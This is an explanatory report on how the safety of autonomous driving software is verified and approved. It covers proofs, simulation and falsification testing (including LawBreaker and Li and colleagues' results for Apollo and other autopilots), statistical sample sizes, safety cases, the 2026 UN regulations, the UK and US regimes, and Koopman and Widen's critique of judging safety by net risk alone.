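Researchers have started to verify the networks themselves. Manas and colleagues describe a method by Manginas and colleagues that tests whether small changes to an input can alter the conclusions of a system that combines a neural network with logical rules. An exact answer takes too long to compute for large systems, so the method calculates bounds, which may fail to confirm that a conclusion is stable even when it is. A successful check shows that slightly different images lead to the same conclusion, but it cannot show that the conclusion is correct, because no formula defines what a pedestrian looks like.

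### Proofs for the four conditions

| Condition | What researchers have proved | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A car that keeps its distance does not hit the car in front; nobody collides if everyone complies | Limits on braking and response times; correct perception |
| Arrival | A car completes one manoeuvre, such as stopping at a chosen point on the shoulder | A suitable starting position; limits on the movements of nearby vehicles |
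| Third parties | The same results on collisions, but nothing about delay or obstruction | As for safety, with reasonable behaviour by pedestrians |
| Law | A plan satisfies a few formalised rules, such as those on safe distance and speed, for the next few seconds | The formula states the law correctly; the predictions are right; a legal plan exists |

A goal-aware proof could show that the taxi reaches a space and leaves 3 m beside it for the ambulance. The ambulance may still be delayed by forty seconds, because the drivers ahead also have to make room.

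The taxi must stand still while the school bus's arm is out, but it can do so only if it has room to stop. With the parameters above, stopping from 10 m/s takes up to 21.9 m, so the taxi may be unable to obey if the arm swings out when the taxi is 10 m away. An engineer can complete the proof by assuming that the bus always flashes a warning early enough, or by adding an exception for vehicles that are already too close to stop. The assumption makes the result depend on the bus driver, and the exception is valid only if the local traffic code also contains it.

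## What simulation and track tests show

An engineer can test whether the taxi will stop for the school bus by having its software drive up to a simulated bus many times. Unlike a proof, this requires no mathematical model of the software, so it also works for neural networks that are too large to verify. The value of the results depends on how engineers choose and judge the runs.

A scenario test has five steps:

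1. The engineer describes an abstract scenario without numbers: the taxi approaches a stopped bus, and the bus extends its arm.
2. The engineer sets parameter ranges, such as a speed of 5 to 12 m/s and a distance of 20 to 40 m to the stopping point when the arm comes out.
3. A program picks one value from each range, and the simulator runs this concrete scenario with the taxi's software in control.
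4. The simulator records the trace.
5. A test oracle, a program that judges the run, checks the trace against a formula such as the bus rule and returns "pass" or "fail".

*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) divides this work among a test case generator, a simulator and an oracle. The oracle does the same job as a monitor but has better information, because the simulator tracks where everything is. It can read the full trace and report a violation even if the taxi's own software failed to detect the arm.

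### Searching for the worst run

Falsification is a search for the parameters that minimise a formula's robustness. A value below zero means the search has found a violation. Suppose the taxi responds after 0.5 s and brakes at 4 m/s². From speed $v$, it needs $0.5v + v^2/8$ metres to stop, and the margin is the distance to the stopping point minus this braking and response distance.

| Run | Speed (m/s) | Distance when the arm comes out (m) | Needed to stop (m) | Margin (m) |
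|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 35 | 12 | 23 |
| 2 | 10 | 25 | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 25 | 24 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 20 | 24 | −4 |

No such equation exists for real driving software, so the search program has to run each combination to measure its margin. It then makes small changes to the combinations with the smallest margins, runs those, and repeats the process. The search can get stuck on a combination with a smaller margin than any similar one and miss a much smaller margin elsewhere, so finding no violation does not show that the software has none.

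### LawBreaker

Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) used a search of this kind in *LawBreaker* to test Baidu's Apollo against traffic law. They objected that existing tools checked little more than whether the car reached its destination without a collision. A car that ran red lights could still pass such a test.

Their language for traffic law builds on signal temporal logic and describes the road from the driver's position. Its variables include the colour of the light ahead, whether a stop line is within a given distance, and whether a vehicle with priority is ahead. The rules do not refer to a particular map, so the same rule works in any scenario.

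Sun and colleagues examined 60 Chinese traffic rules and could express 57 of them in their language. One exception was the duty to obey ferry staff, which they considered too vague. The simulator could test only 24 of the rules, partly because its maps lacked features such as railway tracks, and it could test none of the 12 highway rules. They also translated Singapore's traffic laws to show that the language works for other countries, but ran their experiments on Chinese law.

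The program first lists the different ways to break each rule. For example, "always (if A or B, then C)" is broken if A happens without C or if B happens without C. The program writes each violation as a formula and searches for a trace that satisfies it. It does this by maximizing the robustness of the violation formula, whereas ordinary falsification minimizes the robustness of the rule. If the limit is 80 km/h and the car reaches 85, the violation formula has a robustness of 5.

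The search uses a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding. It starts by running random scenarios and favours those that come closest to a violation it has not yet found. It then mixes their settings and randomly changes positions, speeds, the weather, the time of day and the types of vehicles and pedestrians. This is a form of fuzzing, in which a program generates many varied inputs to provoke failures.

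Apollo broke 14 of the 24 testable rules, and 173 of the generated tests ended in an accident. In one run, the car had reached the stop line when the light turned yellow, but it hesitated so long that it crossed on red. In another, it had room to stop but rushed through on yellow and caused an accident. These results are for Apollo 5.0 and 6.0, which are now old versions.

Some of the formulas are also stricter than the law, so a count of broken formulas can include lawful driving. The Chinese rule allows vehicles to pass on green, but the formula requires a car at the line to start moving within two time steps unless a vehicle or pedestrian with priority is ahead. A taxi that waits because traffic is blocking the far side of the junction would break the formula, though not the rule as quoted. Another formula requires the car to stop if the light is yellow and the line is within a distance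 of 3.5. If that means metres, a taxi 3.5 m from the line that responds in 0.3 s and brakes at 8 m/s² cannot stop in time if it is travelling faster than about 20 km/h.

### Tests that the car could pass

Li and colleagues tested four open-source autopilots: Apollo 8.0, Autoware, and the ones supplied with the CARLA and LGSVL simulators. They calculated in advance whether a safe manoeuvre existed, so that they would not blame the software for situations no driver could handle.

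In one scenario, the car faces a yield sign at speed $v$ and distance $x_e$ from a junction. Another car is approaching on the main road at the speed limit $v_{\max}$, at distance $x_a$ from the junction. A third vehicle stands at distance $x_f$ beyond it. Let $B(v)$ be the car's braking distance, and let $T(v,x)$ and $V(v,x)$ be the time it takes and the speed it reaches when it accelerates from $v$ over distance $x$. If the junction is $c$ metres long, the conditions are

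$$x_e \ge B(v) \qquad x_a \ge v_{\max}\,T(v,x_e+c) \qquad x_f \ge B\big(V(v,x_e+c)\big)$$

The first condition means the car can still stop and wait. The second means it can clear the junction before the other car arrives. The third means it can then stop behind the vehicle ahead.

At 10 m/s, Apollo needs 17.3 m to brake, so it starts 17.3 m from the junction. To clear the 24 m junction, it must drive 41.3 m, which takes about 3.3 seconds and brings its speed to about 15 m/s. In that time, a car on the main road at 80 km/h covers about 73 m. Apollo then needs about 32 m to stop. A safe crossing is possible if the approaching car is at least 73 m away and the stationary car is at least 32 m beyond the junction. The hardest fair test uses these minimum distances, and the researchers concentrated their tests around them.

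Besides accidents, the oracle checked that two vehicles were never in the junction together and that the tested car did not stop inside it, enter on red or remain there when the side road got a green light. It also recorded software crashes and cases where the car got stuck and blocked the other vehicle. The table shows the share of tests with a defect, calculated from the counts in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*.

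| Scenario | Apollo | Autoware | CARLA | LGSVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.8% | 18.0% | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| Changing lanes | 33.3% | 0% | 17.5% | 10.5% |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 55.4% | 38.8% | 47.5% | 58.1% |
| Crossing at traffic lights | 27.9% | 16.7% | 0% | 100% |

Of the 14,506 tests, 3,962 (27.3 per cent) revealed a defect. The researchers chose situations close to the limit of what the cars could do, so this is not a failure rate for ordinary driving. Autoware had no defects in the lane-change tests, but this doesn't show that it can change lanes safely, because it stayed in its lane in all 381 tests, even when the next lane was clear. LGSVL's 100 per cent defect rate has a single cause. It decided to cross on green, detected the yellow light too late to stop before the junction, and stopped in the middle.

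Apollo's few merging accidents show why random testing can miss a fault. Starting from a standstill, Apollo hit the approaching car when that car began 90 m away and the vehicle ahead was at least 90 m away. It waited safely when the approaching car began at 85 m and merged safely at 95 m. A test that picked both distances at random between 0 and 320 m would place the approaching car between 85 and 95 m away, with the vehicle ahead at least 90 m away, in fewer than one run in 40.

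### Wrong verdicts

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) argues that many test methods fail cars for events the cars could not have prevented (false rejections) and pass cars that were merely lucky (false acceptances).

False rejections are common when a program controls the surrounding traffic and tries to provoke a crash. The table shows earlier analyses that Li and colleagues cite.

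| Source of the tests | Accidents | Not attributable to the tested car |
|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (78.6%) |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32.3%) |
| CARLA Leaderboard | 104 | 25 (24.0%) |

In another method, which used random starting positions and traffic at constant speed, other vehicles caused all 1,109 accidents. An accident count such as LawBreaker's 173 is therefore weak evidence about the software until somebody establishes who was at fault. Fault also needs to be established for the fourth run at the school bus. The taxi could not have stopped in 20 m if its brakes guarantee only 4 m/s², but with 8 m/s² it would have needed only 15 m, and the violation would be its own fault.

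False acceptances are harder to notice because nothing goes wrong. A car that passes a green light at constant speed may be driving well, or it may not have detected the light. Li and colleagues also consider two cars that merge at the same constant speed and collide only if their distances to the merge point differ by 10 m or less. If testers pick both distances at random between 0 and 100 m, a car that ignores the other will pass 81 per cent of the tests. They therefore count a test as relevant only if the car has to change its speed to pass.

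### Passing a hard test and failing an easier one

Engineers often test the hardest case and assume the car can handle easier ones. Li and colleagues call an autopilot rational if this assumption holds. They applied their method to the original four autopilots and to four that use neural networks to turn sensor data directly into driving decisions: InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive.

Five of the eight autopilots were not rational. All four neural-network autopilots passed some tests but failed easier versions, with failure rates of 1.7 to 7.3 per cent in the scenarios affected. Apollo did the same in 3.9 per cent of its lane-change tests. Apollo also behaved inconsistently, though not dangerously, when merging at 15 m/s. It went ahead when the approaching car was 65 to 85 m away, but usually waited when that car was 90 to 150 m away.

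When the only other car was 35 m from the merge point, LMDrive merged ahead of it. When the researchers added a second car 10 m behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the second car should have made no difference.

The 2025 results give Autoware a failure rate of 61.2 per cent at yield signs. This appears to be a mistake, because the counts from 2024 give 38.8 per cent failures and 61.2 per cent passes.

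The second property is determinacy. If an autopilot completes a manoeuvre safely, it should also succeed when a test starts from any point along the way. All eight autopilots lacked determinacy when accelerating, and seven lacked it when braking. For example, Apollo needs 31.7 m to stop when it starts braking at 15 m/s, but 20.4 m when it has already braked from 20 m/s to 15 m/s.

The braking result is less alarming than it sounds, because Apollo limits how quickly its braking can build up. At the same speed, a car that is already braking hard stops sooner than one that has just begun to brake. Some of the inconsistency might disappear if the test's description of the starting state included acceleration. Even so, a pass from 20 m/s does not show that the car can stop in the same remaining distance from 15 m/s.

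If an autopilot is neither rational nor determinate, passing a test shows little beyond how it behaved in that run. Li and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot give strong enough guarantees and that developers should design autopilots to be testable. They consider this difficult for systems that rely on neural networks throughout. But they tested no commercial robotaxis, and they acknowledge the objection that industrial systems may be more trustworthy.

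### Comparison with a careful human

An oracle can also compare the car with a reference driver, such as Waymo's model of an attentive, unimpaired human, in the same simulated conflict. The conflict can be a reconstruction of a real crash, with the software in place of one of the drivers.

This standard differs from Li and colleagues' condition that a safe manoeuvre exists. Suppose the taxi is travelling at 10 m/s when a pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead. The taxi can respond in 0.3 s and brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 9.25 m to stop. A human driver who takes one second to respond and brakes equally hard needs 16.25 m and hits the pedestrian. If the taxi hits her too, it has done no worse than the human, but it has failed a test that it could have passed by stopping in time.

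Li and colleagues add that a car can beat human drivers overall and still fail where they would succeed. Suppose the reference driver avoids a collision in 900 of 1,000 conflicts and the taxi in 950. The taxi has half as many collisions, but the reference driver might have avoided 40 of its 50. An evaluator can find those 40 by comparing the two drivers conflict by conflict.

### Lateness, obstruction and traffic law

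A car can do well on collision tests by standing still, so some test methods also measure whether it makes progress. Li and colleagues found that Apollo was needlessly cautious in 12.7 per cent of its merging tests. Autoware, MILE and Transfuser did not change lanes in any of the situations tested. A taxi that never changes lanes could get stuck behind the delivery van even where the law allows it to pass.

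These tests show whether a car goes ahead, but not whether the passenger arrives within 25 minutes. Each one covers a single manoeuvre, while the trip includes dozens in traffic that varies by the hour. An operator could simulate the whole 9 km route and count late arrivals, but the result would depend on how realistic the simulated queues, traffic lights and unloading times were.

The third-party condition gets even less attention. In 212 of its 2,688 lane-change tests, Apollo got stuck partway and blocked the approaching vehicle. A collision count would miss this obstruction, but the verdict does not include how long the other vehicle had to wait. LawBreaker's language could express part of the ambulance rule because it has variables for the type and distance of the vehicle behind. It has no variable for the free width beside the taxi, which determines whether the ambulance can get through.

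LawBreaker covers an unusually large share of traffic law. Li and colleagues report that most test methods ignore the law or check only simple rules, such as stopping at red lights. To check priority rules, the oracle needs data on how lanes and signs relate to each other, which simulators often do not provide. An engineer testing the school-bus rule may first have to add the bus, its arm and the rule itself.

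### From the simulator to the road

A pass in simulation carries over to the road only if the simulator reproduces the factors that determine the outcome. Sun and colleagues gave Apollo the exact positions of surrounding objects instead of making it detect them, because its perception software was still under development. Their tests therefore checked Apollo's decisions but could not reveal detection failures, such as not recognising a stop arm.

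The simulated vehicle can also be too capable. From 15 m/s, CARLA's autopilot stops in 15.8 m, half the distance that Apollo needs. The distances that Li and colleagues calculated for LGSVL imply that it can cross the 24 m junction from a standstill in about 1.8 seconds, which would take a constant acceleration of roughly 15 m/s². Apollo's limit is 2 m/s². If LGSVL passes a test with such acceleration, the result is weak evidence of how a real taxi would perform.

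Timing inside the computer is another difference. Apollo and Autoware can each respond differently to the same situation, depending on the order in which their software modules run. The researchers fixed this order to make their results repeatable, but a car without this restriction might behave differently on two identical approaches.

Track tests remove some of these differences because the car has real brakes, tyres and sensors. Engineers can still control the surrounding vehicles, though less freely than in a simulator. Track tests are too slow to cover thousands of variations, so they may be most useful for checking the simulator by running the same scenario in both. Suppose the simulated car brakes at 8 m/s², but the real car reaches only 6 m/s² on a wet track. With a response time of 0.3 s, the stopping distance from 10 m/s rises from 9.25 to 11.3 m. Every simulated pass at that speed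 with less than 2 m to spare is then doubtful in the rain.

Even if simulation results match track results perfectly, the behaviour of other people remains uncertain. Simulated drivers may give way more or less readily than real ones. In some of the merging tests, Apollo got through safely only because the approaching car, which also had an autopilot, slowed down.

### How many runs are enough

Statistical testing does not require the software to be rational or determinate. If engineers draw scenarios at random from the situations that the taxi will meet, they can limit its failure rate however erratic it is. Suppose the true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below $p$, this chance must be at most 5 per cent:

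$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a failure rate of one in 1,000, this gives 2,995 runs without a failure. As a rule of thumb, the number is three divided by the rate. If one run fails, the engineers need about 4,740 runs in total to support the same claim.

Simulation cannot practically demonstrate much lower failure rates. Li and colleagues put the required reliability at around one failure in 100 million hours. Demonstrating that would take about 300 million hours without a failure. A thousand simulators, each running ten times faster than real time, would need more than three years to complete those hours.

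The runs must also be independent. DoppelTest, another test generator, produced 52 accidents in 330 scenarios, but Li and colleagues report that only four were distinct. The others differed only in objects that did not affect the tested car. Successful runs can repeat in the same way. If 3,000 of them are 100 situations repeated 30 times each, they support a claim that the failure rate is below 3 per cent, not below 0.1 per cent.

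The limit also holds only for the mix of situations in the test. If one run in 100 includes a school bus with its arm out, 2,995 runs contain about 30 such encounters. Even if the taxi passes them all, its failure rate at buses could be as high as 9.5 per cent. In a district where one trip in ten meets such a bus, that alone would allow almost one failed trip in 100, about ten times the limit. For this reason, *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* rejects billions of simulated miles as a convincing argument unless the developer shows how they relate to real situations.

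Engineers can run fewer simulations by testing rare situations more often than they occur, then adjusting the results for their real frequency. This method is called importance sampling. Suppose a difficult bus encounter happens on one trip in 10,000. The engineers simulate 1,000 of these encounters, and the taxi fails in 50, or 5 per cent. The estimated failure rate from this cause is therefore one in 200,000 trips. Random testing would need about 200,000 simulated trips to produce one such failure. The adjustment depends on knowing how common the encounter is. If it happens on one trip in 1,000, the true rate is one failure in 20,000 trips, and running more simulations would not reveal the error.

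## Safety cases and approval before release

Before the taxi carries its first passenger, someone has to decide whether the evidence for its safety is good enough. A proof about braking depends on assumptions about the road, and the value of a passed simulation test depends on how realistic the simulator is. A safety case connects such results in a structured argument that the taxi is acceptably safe for a stated use, so a reviewer can look for the weakest part.

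### A small safety case for the school bus

Suppose the engineers want to show that the taxi obeys the bus rule. Their safety case could contain these parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In its operational design domain, the taxi drives past no more than 1 in 1,000 school buses whose arm is out |
| Argument | It drives past a bus only if it misses the arm, plans wrongly or cannot stop. These failures occur at no more than 5, 2.5 and 2.5 buses in 10,000 |
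| Evidence | 6,000 recorded approaches without a missed arm; 12,000 simulated approaches without a planning error; a braking proof, track tests and maintenance records |
| Assumption | Every bus flashes its warning lights long enough before the arm comes out for the taxi to stop |
| Doubt | The recorded approaches may not include every angle from which the taxi can meet a bus |

The argument divides one claim into three smaller ones that different teams can check. The first two sample sizes are three divided by the rate, a rule of thumb for runs without a failure, so each of these two limits holds with 95 per cent confidence. Even if the braking evidence is equally strong, the three limits together support the claim with only 85 per cent confidence, so the engineers need more data than the table shows.

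Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that would overturn an argument. Suppose the taxi meets one bus in 100 from a side street where it cannot see the stop arm, and drives past half of those buses. It would then pass 5 in every 1,000 buses illegally, five times the limit, even though all the evidence in the table is accurate. Waymo gave this kind of explanation for the car that drove around a school bus in 2025.

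The engineers could record approaches from side streets and improve the software until the claim holds there too. They could also narrow the claim by keeping the taxi off certain streets when school buses run. Or they could have the taxi treat every stopped school bus as if its arm were out unless it can see that the arm is folded. This third option is the safest for the children, but the passenger may wait several minutes behind an empty parked bus.

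The UL 4600 standard, which the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, requires a safety case for an autonomous product and lists topics the case must cover, but it does not set a pass mark for the vehicle's driving. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides reusable argument patterns from the University of York, known as SACE. The top-level SACE argument has one branch for operation inside the intended conditions (the school bus) and another for operation outside them (the fog at the sixth kilometre).

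SACE also requires a separate argument that the list of hazardous scenarios is complete, and a reviewer should ask about side streets when checking it. But Hawkins and colleagues assume that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". They consider this extremely challenging to define, partly because people may judge the risk of an autonomous system differently from that of a conventional one, and partly because somebody has to weigh the new risks of autonomy against its possible safety benefits. Similarly, the safety case can show that the taxi meets the figure of 1 in 1,000 in the table, but not that this figure is strict enough.

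### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a separate agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it was expected to take effect in about a month, but the formal notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. The regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth object, and it can take effect no earlier than the end of January 2027.

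Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that both sets of rules centre on the safety case. The manufacturer must present claims, arguments and evidence to an approval authority or, under the Global Technical Regulation, to a designated assessor in some countries. It must also run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until the vehicle leaves service. According to Sidley, the draft requires regular independent internal and external audits of this system.

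The evidence must come from simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. The manufacturer must also show that its simulations are credible, and authorities can demand demonstrations or further tests. After release, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use the findings to update its list of hazards. Each vehicle also needs a recorder for safety-related data, with protection against tampering.

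The four conditions of the example trip appear very unevenly in these rules:

| Condition | How it appears |
|---|---|
| Safety | The car's driving must not cause a collision. If it cannot avoid one, it "shall aim to mitigate its severity" |
| Law | The car must comply with traffic law |
| Third parties | The car must not create unreasonable risk for other road users. A separate paragraph concerns vehicles with priority, such as ambulances |
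| Arrival | No requirement |

The overall standard applies mainly to safety. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation, defines it as being at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The system must also be free from unreasonable risk. According to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, this requirement covers both the people in the vehicle and other road users.

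Like the EU rules, these rules have no arrival condition because they cover only the driving task, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* defines as the "real-time operational and tactical functions required to operate the vehicle".

The same page describes a proposal to make the automated driving system always responsible for detecting and responding to priority vehicles. The proposal would delete examples in which a remote operator steps in. The taxi could then not depend on somebody in a control room to move it out of the ambulance's way. The summary doesn't give a minimum width that the taxi must leave or a maximum delay.

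Drafters have also discussed who counts as a third party. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) reports that Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". The draft already lists animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question to a July meeting.

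### Why the drafters preferred an argument to a fixed test

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks. The European Union had already moved in this direction with its own rules, which combine tests with documents from the manufacturer. It reasoned that automated driving systems are so complex that tests alone cannot show the absence of unreasonable risk in all relevant scenarios throughout the system's life.

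If an authority published a test in which a bus stops 30 m ahead and extends its arm, every manufacturer would soon pass it. The test would show little about how vehicles handle side streets, and developers would have a reason to optimise for the published case. In a safety case, the manufacturer has to explain why its tests cover the situations the taxi will meet.

China has developed a more detailed alternative for checking compliance with traffic law. GlobalAutoRegs (2025) describes 12 core driving tasks and 398 evaluation criteria, which testers check in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads. Such a list lets an authority compare two manufacturers directly and can also complement a safety case. China's representative told the drafters of the UN rules that China's national regulation builds on their draft and adds more detailed provisions.

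#### Who decides what counts as careful

Critics of the safety-case approach object that it lets manufacturers choose the standard they are assessed against. The wording of the guidance partly supports this objection. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept of a competent and careful driver. They may compare the car with a driver model or with a list of good behaviours, and no approach is treated as better than another.

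The choice of reference driver can decide the result. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 12 m in front of a car travelling at 10 m/s, and every driver brakes at 8 m/s². A taxi that responds in 0.7 s hits her at about 16 km/h. A well-written safety case could compare the taxi with a reference driver who responds in 1 s or with one who responds in 0.5 s. The first hits her at about 30 km/h, so the taxi looks better than a careful human. The second stops after 11.25 m and does not hit her, so the taxi looks worse.

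The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) argued in comments on the draft EU rules that authorities should set the minimum acceptable level of safety, which neither the manufacturer nor an individual assessor could then lower. It wanted this minimum to cover serious injuries as well as deaths, and to become stricter over time.

Supporters can reply that the assessor need not accept the manufacturer's choice and may demand more evidence. This helps only if assessors are similarly strict. The 1958 agreement behind Regulation No. 185 provides for countries to recognise each other's approvals, so one lenient authority could affect roads elsewhere. The drafters are preparing guidance to reduce such differences, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists harmonised application by manufacturers, authorities and inspection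 bodies among its aims.

The critics are right about the level of safety, since evidence cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. But this is a weaker argument for relying on tests alone. An authority could set the acceptable level itself, require fixed tests for well-known hazards, such as the school bus, and still demand a safety case for the rest.

### The United Kingdom

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines two of the four conditions in a single legal test. A vehicle passes if its maker intends it to travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally". It needs type approval, which covers technical standards, and a separate authorisation to drive itself on British roads. An in-use regulator can act if the vehicle later performs badly.

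The Act requires ministers to publish safety principles for applying this test, and the Department for Transport published a draft for consultation in June 2026. The draft sets the minimum safety standard at that of careful and competent human drivers. The department considers this higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

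The draft contains ten principles, nine of which describe how the vehicle should behave:

| Condition | Draft principles |
|---|---|
| Safety | Keep control; anticipate hazards; adapt to road and weather; stay within the vehicle's limits |
| Law | Follow traffic law and the Highway Code |
| Third parties | Behave predictably; improve safety for all groups; interact safely with vulnerable road users and emergency services |
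| Arrival | None |

The tenth principle is that the design should take account of the territory where the vehicle will operate. Under the same principle, evidence that compares the vehicle with human drivers should use unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding British drivers in comparable places. This would rule out some of the flattering comparisons that Koopman and Widen describe, though the draft leaves the exact choice of reference driver open.

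The principle on emergency services covers only part of the third-party condition. Under this principle, the vehicle should interact safely with them, which includes detecting their instructions and responding safely. The taxi that stops opposite a parked lorry endangers nobody in the ambulance and may follow every instruction, but it still delays the crew by forty seconds. A regulator would have to read "safely" broadly to count this delay as a failure.

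#### Why the draft has no number

A respondent to an earlier call for evidence and a participant in a government workshop both suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this because early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results and human crash rates vary between types of road. Police records also miss some collisions, and the data from certain regions have been unreliable. Above all, collision counts become available only after release, too late to help decide whether to authorise the vehicle.

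The department therefore wants to judge behaviour, which examiners can observe before release. British driving examiners and vehicle approval officials have adapted the assessment framework for human driving tests to automated vehicles. The Dutch approval authority is considering a similar method, in which the reference is a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

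Public support for the standard is moderate. In an earlier consultation, 56 per cent of respondents favoured it and 39 per cent opposed it. Participants in government workshops found the phrase "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous, and accepted it more readily once they knew it meant better than average.

The draft's reasoning is weak where it moves from individual vehicles to the whole fleet. The department expects that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. But a faulty update could cause ten thousand taxis to make the same mistake on the same morning, which would not happen with ten thousand careful humans. Koopman and Widen give other examples of shared failures, including a power cut that disables traffic lights and an overloaded mobile network. A driving examination would be unlikely to reveal these failures, so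 the yearly fleet monitoring required by the Act has to cover part of what authorisation misses.

### The United States

No federal authority has to approve the example taxi's driving before it carries passengers in an American city. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply with the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover vehicles and their equipment. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and oversee recalls once the vehicles are in use. States set their own conditions for operation, and some, such as California, issue permits.

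Federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective, which makes it hard to add a rule about being "competent and careful". A manufacturer could not certify compliance with that phrase as it does with a braking distance. Many of the standards also predate driverless cars. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 of them apply to unusual vehicle designs, including automated ones.

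NHTSA has concentrated on removing such obstacles. In April 2025, it announced a framework to promote innovation as well as safety, and it has since asked for comments on interim guidance for exempting automated vehicles that companies want to deploy commercially. An exemption lets a company deploy a vehicle that does not meet every standard, but it does not by itself show that the vehicle drives well.

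The United States helped to draft the UN rules, but their adoption does not change American law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and to give notice of its reasons if it cannot. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not turn the text into federal regulations, though manufacturers may follow it to sell the same vehicle in several markets. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and aims to replace state rules with a federal framework.

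In Britain, the developer will have to satisfy the government before release that its autonomous taxi can handle an encounter with a school bus. In most of the United States, the developer decides this itself, and the federal regulator learns from the taxi's performance on the road whether the decision was right.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has published guidelines for deciding whether a new version of its software is ready. The predicted rate of collisions is one of several criteria. The others cover system safety, cybersecurity, performance in collision-avoidance tests, compliance with the rules of the road, interactions with pedestrians and cyclists, and impeded progress, which means cars getting stuck or holding up traffic.

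For the example trip, the criteria on road rules and impeded progress matter most. A version that injures nobody could still fail the road rules criterion by driving past the bus, or the impeded progress criterion by blocking the ambulance. The impeded progress criterion also covers the worst failures to meet the arrival condition, such as a taxi that never gets past the van, but it doesn't cover a car that keeps moving and arrives nine minutes late.

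Severe crashes are too rare for Waymo to measure their rate before a release, so it has to predict the rate. Koopman and Widen cite Waymo's method of estimating severe outcomes from the more common minor ones. They question how accurate such forecasts can be, since a single defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes that could not have been predicted from earlier minor ones.

Waymo's published criteria do not include the pass marks, so an outsider can see what the company considers but not how strict it is. In the case of the software behind the school-bus recall, the criteria alone cannot show whether the review failed to reveal that the cars could drive past a stopped bus or whether the reviewers knew of the risk and judged it acceptable. Waymo would need better tests if the review missed the risk, or a stricter limit if the reviewers accepted it.

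### The case against net risk as the only criterion

Koopman and Widen argue that a vehicle should meet six requirements together before anyone calls it acceptably safe:

- It is at least as safe as human drivers in comparable conditions.
- It does not shift risk onto vulnerable groups.
- It does not drive negligently.
- Its developer follows the industry's safety standards.
- It meets regulatory limits on specific risks as well as on the total.
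- Its deployment is ethically acceptable and fair.

Koopman also led the original drafting of UL 4600, so he has an interest in the fourth requirement. The case for the other requirements does not depend on that standard.

One of their reasons is the practical difficulty of measuring deaths before release. In the United States, about one person dies for every 74 million miles of driving. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet does no worse, its operator would need about 222 million miles without a death. According to the Department for Transport, Waymo had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver by January 2025. At the US rate, human driving leads to less than one death on average over that distance, so even zero deaths would have proved little about the fleet's death rate. The British rate is one death per 192 million miles, so an operator there would need about 576 million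 miles without a death. Net deaths therefore cannot serve as a measured criterion for an early release, and any claim about them is a forecast.

A fleet can also have a lower death rate than human drivers even if its computer drives worse than a human would in the same car. In an example that Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy, a fleet has 10 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, but only because its cars have automatic emergency braking and many older cars do not. Suppose that, over some distance, average human-driven cars cause 100 deaths, while the fleet's model, which has emergency braking, causes 80 with a human driver and 90 with the computer. The computer is 10 per cent better than the average but 12.5 per cent worse than a human in the same car, so human drivers with emergency braking would prevent more deaths than the computer does.

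Risk can also move from one group to another. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who wrote in 2021 that a vehicle may be unacceptable if it kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The pedestrians get none of the benefit and never agreed to the exchange. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 per cent, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign.

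#### Replies

The main reply is that if a car slightly safer than human drivers is ready for the road, as Kalra and Groves argue, every year spent on further requirements leads to deaths that could have been prevented. The British government similarly argues against demanding more than careful and competent driving, because it expects a higher standard to delay deployment and its safety benefits. Such a delay does serious harm if the cars really are safer, but the argument assumes that they are, and early fleets have too little data to prove it.

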